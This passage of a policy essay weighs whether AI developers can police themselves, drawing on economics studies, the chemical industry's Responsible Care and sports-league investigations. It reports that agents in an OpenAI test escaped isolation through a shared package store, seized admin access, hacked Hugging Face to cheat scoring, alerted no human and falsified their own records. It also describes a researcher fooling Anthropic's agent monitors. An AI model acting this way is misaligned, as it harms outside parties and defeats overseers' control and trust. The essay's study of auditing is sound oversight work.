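Government supervision changes this result. In the model, the body investigates more when the government might investigate too, even if the government is less efficient at it. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports a laboratory experiment whose results matched these predictions, at least for the parameters tested. The model fits AI imperfectly because it concerns brokers who cheat their own customers, while many people an unsafe AI model could harm never bought anything from its developer. If anything, this makes lax enforcement easier, since those people have no contract to protect them.

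Investigations can also make customers less careful. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) found in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* that a self-regulator's investigations can crowd out the penalties customers would otherwise impose by taking their business elsewhere. This can benefit the self-regulator's members at customers' expense. Similarly, buyers might stop asking about an AI developer's tests once it displays the Standards Authority's approval.

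Auditors accredited by such a body may also have weak incentives to find problems. Under the White House Accord, each company chooses its own auditor, which the Cato Institute considers an advantage because it avoids government licensing. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that a verifier selected and paid by the developer has a financial reason not to be strict. A developer may replace an auditor that finds many problems with one that finds fewer.

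A body that finds a breach must then decide whether to tell anyone. The economist Javier Núñez has modelled this decision since *A model of self-regulation* (2001), where he found "scant incentive" for self-regulators to monitor quality and expose fraud. The decision is difficult because the public can interpret exposure in two ways. It may conclude that the body is vigilant, or that its members are so dishonest that even a lax body finds fraud. Either could be right, because vigilance makes each fraud easier to find but also deters members from committing it, so a vigilant body may have more or fewer cases to expose than a lax one.

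Lima and Núñez (2015), in *Does self-regulation work?*, tested a simplified version on 204 students in 17 sessions at the University of Chile. In each round, half the students played organisations and half the public. An organisation was either vigilant, with few members providing poor service, or lax, with many. If it detected poor service, it could disclose this or cover it up. A member of the public then guessed which type it was, and the organisation earned more if the guess was "vigilant". In some sessions vigilant organisations detected poor service 80% of the time and lax ones 20%, and in others the rates were reversed. The researchers told only some groups which version they were playing. The results below come from the 11 sessions that described the game in terms of organisations and service. The other six used neutral language about drawing coloured balls.

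| Who detected more poor service | Did players know? | Detected cases that organisations disclosed | Public's guess after no disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant organisations | Yes | 88% | 75% lax, 12% vigilant |
| Lax organisations | Yes | 35% | 26% lax, 58% vigilant |
| Vigilant organisations | No | 73% | 39% lax, 37% vigilant |
| Lax organisations | No | 50% | 29% lax, 54% vigilant |

Players who knew the odds mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Those who did not had no shared way to interpret an exposure or a silence, and they learned only slowly over 42 rounds. Lima and Núñez think that most real self-regulation resembles the uninformed sessions, and that the reputational reward for exposing fraud is therefore "ambiguous and weak". Students playing for a few dollars are a poor stand-in for the directors of an AI standards body. Still, the public knows very little about how often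 such a body would catch its members, so it seems unlikely to interpret the body's announcements more confidently than the uninformed students interpreted theirs.

### The chemical industry's experience

In 1989 American chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a self-regulatory programme, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members, about 180 firms, to adopt more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year in a report that the chief executive signed but no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the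 association had not expelled any member for failing to meet its requirements.

King and Lenox could test the results because US law already required factories to report their toxic emissions to the government. They used the 1987 to 1996 reports for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and type of production would predict. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 firms outside the programme improved faster than members.

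The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weak. The difference between members and non-members was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. There is stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement.

King and Lenox suggest that a firm could join to appear responsible without doing the work, and that membership offered a kind of insurance, since a firm could say after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. Membership may therefore be most valuable to the firms with the most to hide. This is a problem for a body that relies on a high V to deter breaches, because members may value membership partly for its protection from scrutiny.

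King and Lenox could not have shown that members lagged without the mandatory emissions reports, which came from outside the programme, and they note that such research would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public record exists for AI developers' safety tests. Responsible Care later moved towards outside verification. King, summarising the wider research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, lists impartial checks and some outside source of coercion among the features of programmes that work.

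Surveillance also mattered in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, a later study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) of American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep the promise. Plants were more likely to keep it if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Neither condition clearly holds for the AI companies, which are planning their body without close surveillance by a regulator and after the White House told them to agree on standards before it stepped in further.

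### Can rivals supply the missing incentive?

AI developers may want stricter policing than brokers or chemical firms did, because one developer's breach can hurt the others directly. A company that skips its tests takes customers from those that don't, and an accident could bring regulation down on all of them. The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj calls the companies "hostages of one another" in his Live Science essay *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, start from the observation that professional groups often complain about lower-quality providers and call for their regulation. A small membership strengthens the incentive to police, since each member bears more of the shared damage and has fewer others to rely on.

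Suppose there are three members, and a breach earns the one that commits it $200 million but costs each of the others $150 million. If all three break the rule, each gains $200 million and loses $300 million, so all would be better off under a strict body. They might well vote for one and pay for its investigators. But each member would still gain $200 million by breaking the rule in secret, whatever the others did. The shared interest gives the body a reason to look for breaches, and perhaps a budget, but not access to anyone's test logs.

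Competitors could assess each other's models. In July 2026 Elon Musk proposed that leading developers discuss safety on a call every few weeks and give competitors time to assess major new models before release, according to CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview*. Under his proposal, the government would step in only if a company ignored serious concerns. Competitors have the expertise to find dangerous abilities that a government tester might miss, but they would see only the models that a developer meant to release. Like the testers in Hassabis's plan, they would also need internal records to find skipped tests or supplier deals, and a developer has strong commercial reasons to keep those records from them.

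Competitors also make unreliable judges. A rival gains by delaying another company's release, so it may exaggerate a problem, which raises the chance of punishing an innocent member. It may also overlook a real problem if exposing it would invite questions about its own conduct. With only three members, each knows who complained. For this reason, King and Lenox argue that enforcers should be well-informed outsiders. The chemical companies shared a strong interest in their reputation and met thousands of times a year to discuss problems, yet they did not expel their laggards.

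Thomas's plan for AI companies to regulate each other relies partly on rivalry, but it also includes government supervision and independent directors on the board. Membership would be compulsory, which removes the limit on F because a developer could no longer escape a penalty by resigning. Bhardwaj likewise concludes that private coordination works only within "a broader system of transparency, verification and public authority".

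## What have outside reviewers of AI developers obtained by consent?

AI developers already give some outside reviewers access. One of the most experienced is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR sees only what each developer agrees to show it. In July 2026 OpenAI invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate how its models had hacked Hugging Face. The investigators later published an unusually full account of the terms they worked under.

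### How the incident came to light

OpenAI had been running its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a known software bug into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each on its own task, and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. Many got around this by leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, and using it to reach the internet. Agents in earlier training runs had done the same since May.

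The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the message board and let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
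| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, and took it offline | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face published an account of the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, linked it to the attack and told Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
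| 21 July | OpenAI named its own models as the attackers | Everyone |

The victim had traces of the attack, but OpenAI held the records that could identify the attacker. OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the message board on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know the board existed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

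### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI, METR and Redwood agreed terms on 29 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators could answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed to their behaviour.

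METR had published its own, longer list the day before. It also wanted investigators to ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement left out both questions, along with whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. METR thought the investigation it wanted could take weeks or months.

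OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on the first, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. These are sensible limits for studying the attack, but they exclude the first message boards in May and the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

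All seven questions were about the models and the test, not OpenAI's staff. The investigators had no mandate to assess the 27 June decision to let the test continue, although it fell within the agreed dates. Their mandate also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

### Two days that became six

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. OpenAI planned to give them two days on its premises, ending on 31 July. They began with about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for additional material and received about 200 more transcripts, then all 1.2 million entries late on the final day. In their first report to OpenAI, they warned that they could not draw confident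 conclusions.

On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data, but offered to continue without it if they could state the limitations clearly. OpenAI preferred that they continue, because collecting everything would take much longer, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August. This time they tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger check and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's website.

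OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. When the investigators repeated their test, they traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in their collection. If agents missing from the collection had written at least 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one of their messages less than 4% of the time.

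On this last visit the investigators also found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified its own records, either by making it look as if it had run a different command or by altering a command's output. All the cases they found were small experiments, but the investigators would have missed them if they had stopped after the planned two days.

The investigators could test for completeness because they had two sets of records to compare. OpenAI supplied both, so the comparison would have caught a poor selection of transcripts but not the removal of the same agents from both sets. METR saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

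### What the investigators could not examine or publish

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not vary the model's situation slightly to see what had prompted its behaviour. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

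The three reviewers had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and METR estimates its value at about $400,000.

The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

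The reviewers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They explain in a footnote that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the worry, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher without it.

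### The findings and the criticism

The published findings are unfavourable to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how ExploitGym was scored so that they could cheat. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one.

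Most of what the public knows about mistakes by OpenAI's staff comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. OpenAI deserves credit for revealing the alert of 27 June in its report. The investigators had not seen that report in advance and did not check its claims. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. It describes the work of METR and Redwood as an assessment of "model behavior", which is a fair description of what OpenAI's terms allowed.

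Critics thought three people with seven questions were too few for an incident of this size. Some argued that a report should not count as independent if the company under investigation can redact it and the investigators need that company's goodwill to be invited again. Others pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when its data proved inadequate. METR considers the exercise an "excellent precedent". The critics seem right about the terms, though they could judge those terms only because the investigators had secured the right to publish them.

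The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the same incident in the week the reports came out, according to Axios. OpenAI cannot limit that inquiry to seven questions it chooses.

### METR's review of four developers

METR had obtained broader access earlier in the year, when no developer was responding to a public crisis. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, and gave it non-public information about how they used those models. METR also prepared a private report for each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR on the agreements. The review did not depend on a company releasing a model.

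A METR researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher, acting as a misbehaving agent, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Anthropic also benefited from this access, because it learned of a weakness that a real attacker might have exploited.

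METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers give it free access and computing, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR therefore doesn't depend on developers for fees, but it still depends on them for access.

METR also has to keep secrets. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. A self-regulatory body that asked METR whether a developer had an undisclosed model would probably not get an answer.

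### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's premises or systems, might take trade secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make an evaluator more dependent on a single client.

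Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. One of the sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

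OpenAI's practice may be reasonable for most secrets, but some information is both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. For example, competitors might want the redacted details of how OpenAI trained its research model, and so would anyone trying to work out why the model behaved as it did. Under some existing contracts, the developer decides whether such information is published, because evaluators need its consent to publish confidential information, according to a contract that Reuters saw.

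Evaluators have published a letter setting out their minimum conditions, which are independent control of their findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter gives evaluators some collective bargaining power, but a developer that dislikes its conditions can look for an evaluator willing to accept weaker ones. The White House Accord does not prevent this, because it requires an external auditor or evaluator without specifying how the review should work. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When it announced this in September, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

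### How much assurance can a review provide?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how far people can rely on an audit. The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust at the lowest level and assumes that the company may be trying to cheat at the highest.

| Level | Typical time and access | What could still go undetected | Rough cost |
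|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, plus a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems and training runs; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; samples of training and testing logs, compute records, safety documents, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; all models, training data and internal messages about safety, with authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
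| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor needs at least AAL-3 to find undisclosed arrangements. An AAL-2 auditor can discover that a company cherry-picked its test results by reproducing some of the tests, but has to assume that the company isn't actively lying and that the sampled records are typical. An AAL-3 auditor can check all of the company's compute use and detect large hidden training runs, if the accounts of that use are good enough.

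Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought in January that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. They also want someone other than the audited company to pay for it. The auditors that companies are due to hire under the Accord by 31 December are therefore unlikely to provide AAL-3.

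The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit neatly into these levels. It lasted only six days, but the investigators read agents' raw reasoning and checked how much of the relevant activity they had records of. They used free computing worth about as much as the total cost of a typical AAL-1 audit. A body doing similar work without the developer's help would have to pay for that computing.

### Can auditors make do with less access?

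If developers resist giving deep access, auditors might instead ask for more computing power or permission to put more questions to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how well this trade works in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model, the number of queries (data) and the size of the auditing network (compute). The lowest level of access covered only the model's answer, the next added the probabilities behind the answer, and the highest added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output.

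The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 simple models for this. Extra access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor had enough compute. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, and an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

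In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with a plausible response that the model had given to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how reliably it rated a false response as more suspicious than an honest one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. An auditor that saw only the answers scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries it made or how much compute it had. Giving the auditor the model's score behind each answer, and then all the hidden layers, raised its average to about 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable.

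The third task was to detect lies told by four openly available language models. With 3,000 transcripts, auditors scored 0.90 on average without access to hidden layers and 0.98 with access to one. With one layer, 100 transcripts were enough for 0.92. For one of the four models, Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers. Auditors trained on one kind of lie did much worse on others, with the average score falling from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data.

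An auditor can therefore accept less access when the developer is honest and the question is about the model's answers. More queries do not help if the developer falsifies those answers in the way the second task simulated, and no number of queries to one model can reveal a second, undisclosed model. In their controlled tests, Goyal and colleagues already knew which responses were false, so an auditor at a real developer would have a harder job.

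### When the developer has something to hide

The only real leverage the investigators at OpenAI had was their right to describe the limitations of their work. They told OpenAI that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack and that they would have to say so. OpenAI then gave them nearly all the transcripts. A developer that wants outsiders to believe a report has good reason to fill gaps that the reviewers would otherwise disclose in it.

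OpenAI had that reason because the incident was already public. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI had admitted responsibility eight days before it agreed terms with the investigators. People were waiting for an explanation and would have noticed if it was inadequate.

Consent also works well for finding problems the developer doesn't know about, such as the weak monitors at Anthropic. A company that thinks its safeguards are sound has little reason to keep testers away, and it can benefit from their results.

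Review by consent works badly when the developer knows about a problem and outsiders do not. Suppose a developer has split a large training run with a partner to stay below a reporting threshold. It can invite respected reviewers, give them full access to a different model, and choose dates that leave out the run. The reviewers could then publish an honest report, including an accurate list of its limitations, without learning that the run took place. If they became suspicious and asked for the developer's compute records, the developer could decline.

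## How do sports bodies investigate hidden deals without subpoena power?

Sports bodies are mostly private organisations that rely on contracts with their members to get information. They cannot order outsiders to testify or hand over documents, with exceptions such as the US horseracing authority, to which Congress gave subpoena power. A football or basketball club that refuses to cooperate with its league's investigators breaks the league's rules and can be punished for the refusal alone, whereas an AI developer breaks no rule by turning down a reviewer's request for compute records.

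The Premier League, the top division of English men's football, is a company owned by the clubs playing in it that season, according to the Court of Appeal's *Manchester City Football Club Ltd v The Football Association Premier League Ltd* (2021). Its rules work as a contract under English law, according to Leigh and Knowles's *Beyond The Pitch* (2026). The League can ask a club for information and documents. If the club refuses, the League can charge it before an independent commission with failing to cooperate, and the commission can fine the club, deduct points or expel it. American leagues also bind their players, through collective agreements with the players' unions.

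An expelled club would lose its opponents and most of its broadcasting income, so a league can impose very large penalties before a club would choose to resign. But the membership contract does not bind sponsors, agents, clinics or banks, and a hidden deal usually involves one of them. In most of the best-known cases, the first lead came from an outsider or a leak, and the league then used its members' duty to cooperate to find out the rest.

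### Secret pay in basketball

The National Basketball Association (NBA) caps what each team can spend on players, which gives a rich team a reason to pay a star in secret. In January 1999 Joe Smith, a former first pick in the league's draft, joined the Minnesota Timberwolves on a one-year contract worth $1.75 million, far below his market value. The team had secretly promised him a later contract worth up to $86 million. Once he had played three seasons for the team, the salary rules would let it exceed the cap to keep him.

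The NBA approved Smith's official contracts without learning of the promise. It came to light after the agent Andrew Miller left Eric Fleisher's agency and took clients with him. Fleisher sued, and the secret agreement turned up among the documents in the lawsuit. In October 2000, after an arbitrator confirmed that the deal existed, the league voided Smith's contract, fined the team $3.5 million and took away five first-round draft picks, two of which it later gave back. Smith and the team had put the promise in writing, presumably because each wanted proof of what the other owed, and this need for proof is a weakness of secret deals generally.

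The NBA's inquiry into the Los Angeles Clippers also began with other people's records. In September 2025 the journalist Pablo Torre reported that Aspiration, a financial company that sponsored the Clippers, had agreed to pay their star Kawhi Leonard $28 million for endorsements, though he appeared to have done no work for it. Aspiration had gone bankrupt that year, and its court filings listed a company of Leonard's as a creditor. The NBA had reportedly looked into demands that Leonard's uncle, Dennis Robertson, made while Leonard was choosing a team in 2019, and had found no violation.

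This time the league had a company and a contract to ask about. It hired the law firm Wachtell Lipton, and the Clippers handed over more than 30,000 documents. Investigators held 30 interviews with more than 20 witnesses, according to Championat's Russian-language report *В «Клипперс» недовольны наказанием Кавая Леонарда за историю с фиктивным спонсором* (2026). Torre's original story concerned one sponsor, but the investigators found that the team had steered deals to Leonard through four of its business partners. Sky Sport's *Caso Leonard-Clippers* (2026) lists the others as Boingo Wireless, Daktronics and Lockton Insurance. The investigators also found that the team had paid personal expenses for Leonard and his representatives.

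The NBA announced its penalties on 2 September 2026. The Clippers lose their first-round picks from 2029 to 2033 and must pay $30 million. The league suspended their owner, Steve Ballmer, for a year. Leonard must pay $700,000, according to CBS News' *NBA finds Clippers violated salary cap rules*. The league also suspended Gillian Zucker, who runs the team's business side, for a year without pay, partly for giving investigators false and misleading statements. It will monitor the team's compliance for five years.

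The Clippers rejected the findings, called the investigation "heavily biased" and promised a challenge. The NBA and the players' union had already agreed that the penalties were final, so the team appears able to challenge them only in court, according to Heavy's *Can Clippers Appeal Kawhi Leonard Ruling?* (2026). The complaint of bias has some basis, since the league chose the investigators and decided the punishment. But economic models of self-regulation predict leniency, and the loss of five draft picks is not a lenient penalty. The NBA imposed it after a journalist had already made the case public, while its 2019 inquiry, which had no such publicity, produced nothing.

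### Borrowing a court's powers

A duty to cooperate may not be enough when outsiders hold all the evidence. In January 2013 the Miami New Times published records from Biogenesis, a Florida clinic that had supplied banned drugs to baseball players. A former employee, Porter Fischer, had taken the records after a dispute over money. Major League Baseball (MLB) asked the newspaper for the records, but it refused. The clinic's owner, Anthony Bosch, did not work for any team, so he could ignore the league too.

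In March 2013 MLB sued Bosch, the clinic and several associates in a Florida court. It argued that by supplying the drugs they had led players to break their contracts, which ban doping. The lawsuit let MLB use the court's subpoenas to seek records from outsiders such as phone and courier companies. Damages were probably not the main aim, because the clinic had little money. The lawsuit also gave MLB something to offer Bosch. In June he agreed to cooperate, and the league agreed to drop him from the suit and cover his legal costs.

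MLB paid $125,000 for other clinic records, which appear to have been stolen from Fischer's car. By August it had suspended 14 players, most of whom accepted their punishment without a hearing. Alex Rodriguez, the most famous of them, appealed his 211-game ban. The arbitrator cut it to 162 games but found that Rodriguez had tried to obstruct the investigation. MLB dropped the lawsuit in early 2014, after it had served its purpose.

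The method worked, but it is a poor model for other private bodies. MLB needed a plausible legal claim, a defendant who wanted the case to end, and enough money to pay both sides' lawyers. A judge who concluded that a plaintiff had sued only to get evidence could dismiss the case or limit the subpoenas. The league also bought documents from a stranger without establishing how he got them, which a body that polices other people's honesty should not do.

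The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most American college sport, took a shortcut that did much more damage to its own case. In 2011 Nevin Shapiro, a fraudster and former prominent supporter of the University of Miami's teams, told Yahoo Sports that he had given improper benefits to dozens of Miami athletes. The NCAA could question the university's staff and current athletes, but it had no power over Shapiro's former associates. Lawyers in Shapiro's bankruptcy case, however, had the power to question witnesses under oath.

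Against the advice of the NCAA's lawyers, its enforcement staff arranged to pay Shapiro's own lawyer to put their questions to two witnesses in the bankruptcy proceedings. After the NCAA's president disclosed the arrangement in January 2013, the association discarded the resulting evidence and soon dismissed its head of enforcement. Miami still lost scholarships and was put on probation later that year, based on the remaining evidence. The university had cooperated and had already penalized itself, and it could reasonably complain that the investigators had exceeded their powers.

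MLB had to persuade a judge to let its lawsuit proceed, and the defendants could object to its subpoenas in open court. In the Shapiro bankruptcy, however, the witnesses did not know that the questions came from a sports body with no standing in the case. An AI standards body would be tempted to use other parties' cases in the same way, because developers, cloud providers and evaluators already face many lawsuits. It could read whatever becomes public in those cases, but it should not secretly influence them.

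### When a refusal counts as evidence

Leagues can assume that missing evidence would have been damaging. In January 2015, National Football League (NFL) officials found that the New England Patriots had used underinflated footballs, which are easier to grip. The league's investigators asked the quarterback, Tom Brady, for relevant messages from his phone, but not the phone itself, and offered to let his lawyers select them. Brady declined. The investigators relied on texts between two Patriots employees and concluded that Brady was probably at least generally aware of the scheme to deflate the balls.

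When Brady appealed against a four-game suspension, it emerged that an assistant had destroyed his phone at about the time he met the investigators. Brady had exchanged nearly 10,000 text messages on it in four months. He said that he always had old phones destroyed. The NFL's commissioner, Roger Goodell, who heard the appeal himself, inferred that the messages would have hurt Brady's case. Brady's representatives offered a list of the people he had texted, so that the league could ask them for copies. Goodell called this impractical, and he was probably right, since the people outside the league didn't have to answer.

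A federal judge threw out Brady's suspension in September 2015, partly because the NFL had not warned players of such a penalty. An appeals court restored it in April 2016 by two votes to one, holding that the collective agreement gave the commissioner wide discretion. The court did not decide whether Brady was guilty. Several scientists argued that cold weather could explain most of the lost pressure, so the league may have punished him for destroying evidence of tampering that never happened. An adverse inference discourages people from refusing to cooperate, but it is less reliable when the other evidence is weak.

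In 2018 the German magazine Der Spiegel published internal emails suggesting that Manchester City's owner in Abu Dhabi had secretly funded the club's sponsorship deals. European football limits how much clubs can lose, and sponsorship counts as income but an owner's subsidy does not. City said that a Portuguese man, Rui Pinto, had obtained the emails illegally, according to CJME, a Canadian radio station. UEFA, which runs European club competitions, asked City for the full email chains, but the club did not provide them. In February 2020 UEFA banned City from its competitions for two seasons and fined it €30 million.

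City appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Switzerland, which accepted the leaked emails as evidence but lifted the ban in July 2020. It found most of the alleged breaches unproven or too old to punish. UEFA had dropped a request for more emails to let the tribunal rule before the next season began (World Soccer Talk, *CAS reveals Man City ignored UEFA investigation, but did not breach FFP*, 2020), so a majority of the panel refused to hold City's silence against the club (Evans, *Uefa only has itself to blame*, 2020). City also presented witnesses whom UEFA's investigators had never questioned. UEFA could have opposed this under its own rules.

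The panel fined City €10 million for obstruction, citing the importance of clubs' cooperation to a body with "limited investigative means", but thought a ban too severe for non-cooperation alone, according to CAS's *Manchester City FC did not disguise equity funding as sponsorship contributions* (2020). A club that expected the full emails to prove the case against it would therefore have done far better to withhold them, paying €10 million instead of losing two seasons in Europe and perhaps €30 million as well. The CAS reasoning is understandable, since hiding money is worse than being unhelpful, but it gives guilty clubs little reason to cooperate. The sports lawyer Dan Chapman makes the same point about the Premier League's later case in TEAMtalk's *Man City face serious sporting sanction after 114 charges verdict*, warning that clubs could buy their way out of trouble if obstruction brings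 only a fine.

### The Premier League against Manchester City

The Premier League investigated the same emails but would not give up evidence to finish sooner. It treated City's refusal to hand over evidence as a breach of contract and asked arbitrators to order the club to comply. The dates up to 2021 come from a Court of Appeal ruling on whether a judgment about the dispute should be public.

| Date | What happened |
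|---|---|
| December 2018 | The League opens its investigation and asks City for documents; City objects |
| August 2019 | The League brings a disciplinary complaint to obtain the documents; City says the commission is not independent |
| October 2019 | The League starts an arbitration instead, asking for an order that City hand them over |
| June 2020 | The arbitrators reject City's argument that they lack jurisdiction and impartiality |
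| November 2020 | The arbitrators order City to supply documents and to make enquiries of third parties; the order is on hold while City goes to court |
| March 2021 | A High Court judge dismisses City's challenge |
| February 2023 | The League brings more than 100 charges |
| September–December 2024 | An independent commission hears the case over 42 days |
| September 2026 | The commission finds nearly all the charges proven |

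The League needed 23 months to get an order for documents and another four to defeat City's challenge to that order in the High Court. City was entitled to make its arguments, and the judge did not find that it had made them as a tactic. But a member that wants to delay an investigation can use the same steps. Every step took place in private, and the public learned of the dispute only when the courts decided to publish their judgments.

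The contract did not bind City's sponsors, so the arbitrators could not order them to do anything. They could, however, order City to ask the sponsors for evidence. A sponsor could still refuse, or send only what suited the club, so the order gave the League a chance of getting the evidence but no right to it.

The parties had searched many millions of documents by the time the case reached a hearing, and City had done most of the searching, according to the Premier League's (2026) published decision. City produced evidence from 24 witnesses and the League from six. The League's case depended partly on circumstantial evidence and on inferences from documents. The commission required strong evidence for charges this serious, and decided that the League had it for all but one category of charge.

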